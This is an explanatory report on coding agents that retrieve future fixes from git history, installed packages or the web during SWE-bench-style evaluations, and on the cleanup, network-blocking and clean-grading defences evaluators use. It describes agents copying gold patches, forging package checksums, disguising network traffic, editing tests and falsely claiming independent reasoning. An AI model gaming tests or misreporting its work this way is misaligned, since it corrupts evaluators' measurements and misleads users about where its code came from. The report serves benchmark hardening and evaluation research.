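A maintainer can delete the future refs and objects, make a *shallow clone* that contains only part of the history, or start a new repository with a single commit.

| Method | What the agent loses | What could still leak | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete future refs and objects | Little or nothing from the project's past | Pointers that the script missed, or objects borrowed from another repository | Compare the number of stored commits with the number in the base commit's history |
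| Shallow clone of the base commit | Everything before the base commit | The full history, if the agent can reach the server | Confirm that the repository has one commit and no remote |
| Fresh repository with one commit | All history, including the original commit identifiers | The old `.git` directory, if it is still on the disk | Confirm that there is one commit, then search the disk for other git data |

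SWE-bench and Epoch AI delete only the later history. This keeps the task closest to real maintenance, since the agent can still use `git blame` and read old commit messages. But the deletion script has to find every pointer to a future commit. It also has to handle repositories that borrow objects from another repository on the same disk, because pruning doesn't remove borrowed objects. Gui recorded agents reading the file where git lists the locations of these objects.

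Two commands give a good check:

```
git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check | grep -c ' commit '
git rev-list --count HEAD
```

The first counts every commit in storage, including borrowed and unreachable ones. The second counts the base commit and its ancestors. If HEAD is at the base commit and the numbers match, no future commit remains in the repository. Agents in Gui's study also used `git cat-file --batch-all-objects` to look for hidden fixes, so the check covers the same commits as a fairly determined search.

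A shallow clone is easy to get wrong. Git's `--depth` option counts backwards from the newest commit, so a shallow clone of the current main branch keeps the future and cuts off the past. If the clone is deep enough to include the base commit, it also includes the commits that came after it. The safe way is to request the base commit itself:

```
git fetch --depth 1 <project address> <base commit>
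```

The server then sends no future commits, so there is nothing to prune. The agent loses the older history, although a larger depth would restore some of it. The base commit keeps its original identifier, which an agent with network access could look up online. If the repository also has a remote, `git fetch --unshallow` can download the missing history. SWE-bench, Epoch AI, Cursor and the Center for AI Safety each chose one of the other two methods.

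Cursor and the Center for AI Safety create a fresh repository with one commit. This is the most thorough of the three approaches because the new repository has no old pointers for a script to miss. It also takes the most history away from the agent, and it can break installation or tests in projects that calculate their version number from git tags. Both teams restore the original history for grading.

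The original history therefore has to be stored somewhere while the agent works. The Center for AI Safety moves it to a hidden directory inside the same container. `git log --all` won't find it there, but a search of the whole disk might, and Gui saw agents run such searches when they found nothing useful in the repository. Keeping the history outside the container until the agent has finished would be safer.

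Starting a new repository with the faulty code as its only commit also removes answers stored in the base commit, which deleting future commits would leave in place. SWE-smith, a set of training tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, had this problem in one training environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, reports that the environment had applied each bug as an uncommitted change, so the base commit still contained the correct code. The agent could see the change with `git diff` and undo it with `git checkout --`.

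Dan and colleagues report that V2's images have no fixing commit in their history, but don't say which method they used. A maintainer who adopts V2 can still run the two counting commands, which also detect later commits other than the fix.

### One cleanup, step by step

Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a cleanup at Superconductor, which builds coding benchmarks from its customers' merged pull requests. The company had tested agents on ten pull requests from its own codebase. An audit of 339 attempts found that the agent had retrieved the merged solution in 49. It reused the solution directly in 32 of those attempts and relied on it while writing its own code in the other 17.

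The company's cleanup keeps one branch at the base commit and removes everything else. For a branch called `task`, the same steps could look like this in git:

```
git remote remove origin
git for-each-ref --format='delete %(refname)' |
  grep -v 'refs/heads/task$' | git update-ref --stdin
rm -f .git/ORIG_HEAD .git/FETCH_HEAD
git reflog expire --expire=now --all
git gc --prune=now
```

The script removes the remote, then every ref except the task branch. It then deletes two files where git stores temporary pointers, because an agent could find a future commit's identifier in them and look it up online. The last two commands clear the reflogs and then prune unreachable objects.

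This version also deletes the tags for old releases, which a maintainer at the time would have had. To keep those tags, the script would need to delete only the ones that fail the ancestry test.

Superconductor also blocked web access to GitHub. It then reran the attempts and found neither the merged commit nor any commit made after the starting point in the agents' logs. Two agents noticed that the history was truncated and tried to fetch more. In the new results, xAI's Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth.

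Superconductor sells this kind of benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Reading the logs is still useful alongside checking the repository, because it can reveal ways to find the fix that the cleanup script's author never considered.

### Why removing the history is not enough

*Avalon-M1* rebuilt its training repositories without future commits, then audited 66 sessions on tasks from OpenSWE, a collection of software repairs. In 24 of those sessions, the agent downloaded the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub. In CAISI's audit, o3 had also solved two tasks by reading newer code from the network.

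A container can also hold other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* (2026), another paper on training agents, describes a model that copied a missing implementation from `build/lib`, a directory where Python packaging tools leave built files. In a different environment, the model found the code it was supposed to write in a parallel source directory, recovered it, and then fixed the import errors. In response, the team removed build files, installed copies of the project, duplicate source directories, and the git history that exposed fixes.

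These examples came from benchmarks other than SWE-bench, but SWE-bench images could have the same problem if an installed package is newer than the base commit. A git check won't find a copy of the fix there. Comparing installed versions with the project's version at the base commit may catch it, and so may searching the disk for a distinctive line from the gold patch.

### Closing the network

Evaluators differ in how much of the internet they block. The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub domains by editing the container's hosts file. Superconductor blocks GitHub's websites and the servers that store its files. Both leave the rest of the internet open, so an agent could still look for the fix on a mirror or in a newer package release. Cursor instead blocks everything except approved package registries.

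CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. Agents in its earlier runs had mostly used the internet to install packages, which an evaluator can do before the agent starts. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, and scores that appeared comparable had been produced under different conditions.

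Epoch AI also allows no network access. It leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and typical causes include tests that need the network.

V2 avoids much of this problem by setting network access separately for each phase of a run. The container has full access during setup. While the agent works, it can reach only the address of the model that powers it. V2 restores access for grading because 32 of the tasks download software while running their tests.

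The team also turned off web tools that run outside the container. Some coding agents send search queries to the model developer's service, which fetches the pages and returns the text. Blocking the container's own connection would not have stopped those searches.

Dan and colleagues introduced the network restriction after an unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. In the earlier formula, *r* was 48% (351 of 731 tasks) and *q* was about 68% (237 of 351), which gives an inflation of 15.6 percentage points.

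That is close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost in Cursor's strict harness. It may be slightly too high, because a model sometimes fails a repeated task by chance, and the figures don't include tasks that it failed the first time and solved the second.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another repair of the benchmark, blocked the leaks. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while only 15 failures became passes, a larger imbalance than chance alone would produce.

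An agent may also try to get around the restriction. In one V2 run, Gemini disguised a request to a Go package server as traffic to the model's address, but the network filter blocked it.

### Grading in a clean container

When V2's team blocked network access, some agents forged code they could no longer download. Go, one of the languages in the benchmark, stores downloaded packages in a cache outside the project's repository. In three tasks, Gemini edited this cache or invented the checksums that identify package versions. Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, each fabricated a package version.

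These forgeries worked because SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used. The harness restored the test files first but left other changes in place. To show how serious this was, the team wrote a scripted agent that received full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED".

V2 instead saves the agent's changes to the repository as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there. SWE-bench's own grading already starts fresh in a similar way. Forged packages and altered programs outside the repository don't carry over, and all the forgeries described above failed in the clean container. If the two containers give different grades, V2 runs two more clean tests and takes the majority result.

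Clean grading deals with what agents do after other shortcuts have been blocked. It would not have caught history mining, because a fix copied from the repository's history is part of the patch. It would also miss a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library, so the team searches patches for signs of forgery.

### Fixes the model remembers

None of these measures affects what a model learned in training. OpenAI's February audit showed how detailed this knowledge can be. GPT-5.2 reproduced the functional change in a Django task's gold patch when given the task's identifier and part of the issue's title. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of another Django task, produced the exact new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that an astropy fix had removed.

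Memory can also help a model pass a test that depends on details the issue doesn't specify. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found signs of the same problem across many tasks. Models were six times better at finding the edited files on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks, even though they had too little context to work out the answer. Like the file-naming test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, this result suggests exposure during training but does not prove that a model remembers any particular fix.

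Memorisation appears to be less of a problem in Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. But Pro's public repositories and their fixes are older than the models that V2 evaluates, and Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a remaining limitation. Their protocol stops an agent from retrieving a fix during the test, but a pass could still come partly from memory.

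Besides using new or private code, evaluators can disguise a task. For a simulation of catastrophe insurance, the *Avalon-M1* team altered historical storms so that the model couldn't recognise the season. A software bug is harder to disguise because the surrounding code usually identifies the project.

### The same cleaning in training

Companies have begun to apply similar repairs to the environments in which they train agents, where a leak can reward copying.

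*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, describes three safeguards. The team removed later commits and other files that could expose the solution, and graded each patch in a separate environment. A model then checked every passing submission for reward hacking, and any it classified as a successful hack earned no reward.

The team also created tasks by removing a feature from a working project and asking the agent to rebuild it. Before training, the team used adversarial agents to search these tasks for surviving copies of the deleted code.

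Some of Beam's candidate tasks came from SWE-Gym, a public training set. *Avalon-M1* had found that its own SWE-Gym environments contained the full project history, including the upstream fixes. Developers who reuse such collections without cleaning them may therefore teach their models to search for future commits.

### High scores without the leak

With the history scrubbed and the network closed, the best systems still solve almost everything in V2.

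| Model | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The team chose the 51 tasks in the Hard split because several families of models had failed them. Opus 5 failed only one of those 51, and four of the full set of 642.

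These results show that a system can score above 99% on tasks of this kind without reading the fix during the test, so high scores do not always depend on this kind of leakage. Even when the team left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs, so finding fixes there could have added at most five points to its score.

But V2's scores don't show that earlier scores on Pro were sound, because the models are newer and the tasks have changed in ways that make them easier to pass. One set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions includes 18 that every system tested on the original version had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

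The effect of the new version is clearer in small models. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that resolved 39.6% of the tasks in the original Pro and 70.2% in the second version. Leaked fixes can't explain that rise, since any leak in the original would have raised the score on the original.

Copied fixes could therefore have raised a score of 80% on the original benchmark, while tests that rejected correct patches could have lowered it. Finding out which effect was larger would require running the same model on V2 under the closed protocol, and that score would still include any problems the model solved by remembering the fix.

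## Whether using the future fix is cheating

Someone who calls history mining cheating may mean that the score no longer measures what it should, that the agent broke a rule, or that the agent knew the benchmark's designers would object. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false. If an agent copies a future fix when no rule forbids it, the score no longer measures what it should, even though the agent broke no rule. An agent that searches the history against its instructions has broken a rule, but if the future fix was already removed from the container, its score is still valid because there was nothing to copy.

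### What the score should measure

Under CAISI's definition, as given by Hamin and Edelman, a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Copying a future fix is solution contamination. The copied patch usually repairs the bug, whereas a patch written to exploit a faulty grader often doesn't.

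A solution can count as cheating under CAISI's definition even if the model broke no explicit rule and had no reason to know the solution was unwelcome. CAISI explains on the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that only the evaluator's intent counts for measurement, because a result obtained against that intent may not carry over to work outside the test. It treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

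SWE-bench's creators made clear in a build script comment that they intended to hide newer commits. Copying a future fix defeats that purpose, whatever the agent believes about doing so.

CAISI also argues that if some models use a loophole, the comparison is unfair to those that keep to the evaluator's intent. Superconductor's results show how this can affect a ranking. After the cleanup pushed Grok 4.5 out of first place, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness and Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code shared the top position, according to Rajendhran. Before the cleanup, GPT-5.4 had retrieved no solutions and Fable 5 had retrieved one. The benchmark had only ten tasks, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

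Intent is a less useful guide where evaluators disagree about what they want to test, as they do about past fixes (in the bluemonday case) and remembered fixes. Unlike Gui, the security company Endor Labs counts a remembered fix as cheating if the patch contains details the agent could hardly have worked out from the code. But these evaluators all object to an agent deliberately seeking out the future commit that contains the fix.

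The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating by the action instead. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats when it takes a shortcut to its goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking the rules. Failed attempts count, and the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Searching a cleaned repository for the fix could therefore be cheating by AISI's definition, even though it can't raise the score. CAISI also calls such attempts "unsuccessful cheating", which stretches its own definition.

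### What the prompts allowed

SWE-bench supplies the issue and the repository, and each harness adds its own instructions. mini-SWE-agent's prompt for the benchmark tells the agent not to change tests or configuration files, but doesn't mention the git history. The prompt AWS used for Opus 4.6 didn't mention git either. Under prompts like these, an agent that runs `git log --all` and opens a later commit breaks no stated rule. The designers' objection was in the build script, which the agent doesn't normally see.

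A prompt can even require the agent to search the repository's history, as the instructions in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* did. An agent in an original container could find the future fix by following those instructions.

Endor Labs, by contrast, prohibits using existing fixes in its benchmark, which tests whether agents can write code that both works and is secure. The prompt, quoted in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), requires a solution based entirely on the agent's own reasoning. It defines cheating to include inspecting the git history for fixes, searching the web for the project's code, fetching from remote repositories, and "any other method of recovering an existing fix".

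Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, broke that last rule on a task from Mako, a Python library for generating text from templates. It left the git history alone but found a fixed copy of Mako in a folder of installed packages. It printed the fixed version of the function it was supposed to repair and copied it character for character, including a comment.

The prompt may still have reduced history mining. Compagna reports that most cases of agents taking fixes from git or the web came from two older models in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 (24 cases) and Opus 4.6 (11 cases), and suggests that the prohibitions are working on newer models. But newer models may take fixes less often for other reasons. Ludwig and colleagues provide better evidence. They changed only the instruction, and most of Qwen's shortcut attempts disappeared.

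A rule can also forbid too much. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents, permits only `git status` and limited uses of `git diff`. Its prompt bans 20 other git commands by name, along with reading `.git` directly and looking for the project's code in installed packages. The prompt is hard to misread, but it denies the agent `git blame` and the project's earlier history as well as its future commits. That may suit a test of memory systems, since the history could supply the same information as the memory, but on SWE-bench it would take away a normal debugging tool.

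CAISI advises evaluators to state "all and only" the rules they intend to enforce. CAISI itself had failed to tell agents on a set of hacking challenges that they couldn't look up the answers online. Its rule for CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known vulnerability, was too broad. It banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but not to look up published analyses or attack code.

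A similar rule for SWE-bench would let the agent read the history that led to the current commit, but not later commits or copies of the fix from elsewhere. Evaluators would have to check the trajectories and fail the runs that break the rule. Otherwise, models that ignored the rule could still score higher than they should, putting models that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

### What the agents' own words show

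An agent may know that a commit is newer than the code it is fixing, that the commit contains the answer, or that the task comes from a benchmark, without knowing that anyone would object to its using the commit. The published trajectories contain good evidence of the first three kinds of knowledge, but not good evidence that agents knew anyone would object.

Claude 4 Sonnet's remark in the pytest-6202 run could have come from a developer backporting a fix, and so could the reasoning of an agent on Superconductor's benchmark. That agent noted that the feature it had to build already existed on the main branch, then cherry-picked the commit.

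DeepSeek V4.1 Flash revealed more about its intent in the Linux kernel run that Gui reproduces. It had already recognised the set-up as a benchmark when it proposed another approach "to get the answer" and began looking for cached kernel packages. By then it was clearly looking for the solution, not background on the bug. When every search had failed, it wrote that it would follow the user's explicit request. This might mean that it saw the searching as outside that request, but the remark could equally refer to the plan it still had to write. It did not call the search forbidden anywhere in the published excerpt.

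Models show clearer awareness of wrongdoing when the shortcut conflicts with their instructions. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five models edited the test file or wrote code to fit the faulty test in 467 of 600 episodes. Two model judges agreed that the agent recognised the conflict in 97% of those episodes, called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%, and considered whether anyone would notice in 35%.

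These percentages don't apply to history mining. Those agents had a specification of what correct code should do and knowingly wrote something else, but reading a later commit violates no instruction in a standard SWE-bench prompt. The study does show that a model can call its own method a hack and still use it.

Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 episodes. Much of the earlier cheating therefore seems to have come from how the models resolved an ambiguous request rather than from being determined to break rules. The instruction in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment also had a large effect, which suggests the same about searching for known fixes, although some attempts continued.

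An agent may be aware of the problem without expressing doubts. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, models often took the prohibited action without discussing it in their written reasoning. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

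Asking a model about shortcuts in general is no more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of its 120 coding episodes.

### The case for resourcefulness

A good developer who receives a bug report checks whether somebody has already fixed the bug. The fix may be on the main branch, in a colleague's branch or in a newer release. Reusing it saves time and is often safer than writing a new one, because other people have already reviewed and tested it. Writing another would also leave the project with two different fixes for the same bug.

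An agent in an original SWE-bench container has good reason to think it is maintaining an old release. The files come from an old version, and the repository has tags for later releases, as a maintainer's copy would. The agent isn't told to act as if those releases didn't exist.

The evaluators also supplied the tools. The Center for AI Safety points out that harnesses such as mini-SWE-agent give the agent unrestricted access to shell commands. Researchers also want agents to use the history well. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) calls for agents trained to identify relevant commits and compare earlier code with the current version. And Rajendhran describes the code from agents that had retrieved Superconductor's merged solutions as solid. On this view, the agent did what a sensible user would want, and any fault lies with whoever left the answer in the repository.

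This is a good defence of the agent, at least when it looks only at branches and tags and no rule forbids it, but it isn't a defence of the score. People use SWE-bench scores to judge how well an agent will repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Those bugs have no later commit with the fix, so the agent can't "peek ahead", as CAISI puts it. The agent may still be able to solve them, just as Opus 4.8 Max probably could have solved most of the bugs whose fixes it copied. But a user can't learn that from a score that combines solved bugs with copied fixes.

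Backporting a known fix is also real work and would make a sensible benchmark. SWE-bench is a poor test of it because the gold patch fits the base commit without adaptation, so an agent can apply it with `git cherry-pick` and do little else. A backporting benchmark would specify which fix to use, use releases where that fix doesn't apply cleanly, and test the adapted version.

The comparison with a developer also becomes less convincing as the agent searches deeper. An agent that uses `git fsck` to recover an unreachable commit is no longer checking for duplicate work, because the project isn't using that fix. Such searches may take skill, but a SWE-bench score is supposed to measure skill at repairing software.

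Access to the repository's history or the internet is a problem when it changes what the score means. Some evaluations test how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, and for those, broad access may be part of the task. Jain does not conclude that every evaluation should remove the history or block the internet, but recommends that teams decide which behaviour they want to measure, build the harness to match, and describe the set-up when they publish results.

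This is also one reason Cursor prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, where agents can keep their usual tools with less risk of finding the answer on the web. Agents can still mine a private repository's history for the fix, though, as Superconductor found. An evaluator who cares about both skills could publish one score with open access and one without it, as Jain did.

### Whether disclosure changes the judgement

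An agent could copy the fix and tell the user that it had done so. This disclosure would not affect its SWE-bench score, which depends only on whether the patch passes the tests, but it would matter to a real user. If the agent names the commit and explains that the patch is a backport, the user can read the original discussion, check for later corrections and decide whether a copied fix is acceptable.

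Ozer and Nti use the term "disclosed cheating" for a similar pattern in their experiment, where a faulty test conflicted with the specification. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke the specification to pass the test in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the test in all 120 episodes and never clearly explained the conflict. In 64 of them, it stated or implied in its report that the code followed the specification.

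Some reports fell between the two, such as those that mentioned a "compatibility value" but not that it broke the specification. An agent would be similarly vague about a copied patch if it wrote only that it had "followed the upstream approach".

In the Mako run, right after printing the installed copy, Opus 4.8 wrote that the copy confirmed "the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". According to Compagna, the earlier trajectory contains no draft or hypothesis that the copy could have confirmed. We can't tell from the remark alone whether the model was trying to mislead anyone, but a user who believed it would have been wrong about where the code came from.

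Disclosure therefore affects how far a user can trust the agent, but it doesn't make the score valid or excuse breaking a rule. It does help evaluators, who can easily find and discard runs in which the agent honestly reports copying the fix. AISI's results suggest that evaluators shouldn't rely on such reports to find the other runs that involved copying.

### A benchmark bug, misalignment or both

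A benchmark of unaided bug fixing has a bug if the agent can reach the future fix, and the SWE-bench team itself described the loophole that way. Calling the agent misaligned requires evidence about the agent as well, because *misalignment* is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers or users want from it.

| Case | Could it distort the score? | Did it break a stated rule? | What is known about the agent's view |
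|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet on pytest-6202 | Yes | None known | It knew that the fix came from a later version |
| Qwen3.6 27B with AWS's history instructions | Yes | No, the prompt required the search | It had been told to search |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Gui's cleaned kernel repository | No, there was no fix to find | None known | It suspected a benchmark and wanted the answer |
| Opus 4.8 on the Mako task | Yes | Yes | It claimed independent reasoning that the trajectory doesn't show |

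The pytest and Qwen cases are benchmark bugs with little sign of misalignment. The Mako case involves both a benchmark bug and misalignment, because the evaluators left a copy containing the fix in the workspace and the agent used it against explicit instructions.

There was no leak in the DeepSeek run, but the agent searched outside the repository for another copy of the code. Gui notes that on a developer's own computer, the same kind of search could reach the home directory, other repositories and stored credentials. A user might well object to that even if they hadn't thought to forbid it.

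One set of runs isn't enough to call a model aligned or misaligned. Gui also tested Opus 4.8 on 20 tasks and recorded only one suspicious pattern, in which the model inspected installed packages while repairing a build failure. Gui considers this ordinary engineering for such a task and concludes that the problems reported in earlier Claude models have been resolved. Yet Jain found that the same model, at its maximum reasoning setting, looked up the fix online in more than half of its SWE-Bench Pro runs. The model's good behaviour in Gui's closed containers may not extend to a setting like Jain's, where the answer was easy to reach.

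If the same leak exists in training tasks, it rewards copying and can also contribute to misalignment. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier research in which learning reward hacks in real coding environments led models to misbehave more broadly. That research doesn't show that history mining in particular has this effect, but it gives developers a reason to care about leaks that seem harmless.

Prompt rules may also be less effective in training than in evaluations. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks with three known ways to exploit the grading. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced this but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. Cleaning the training repositories is therefore a safer remedy for history mining than a prompt rule.
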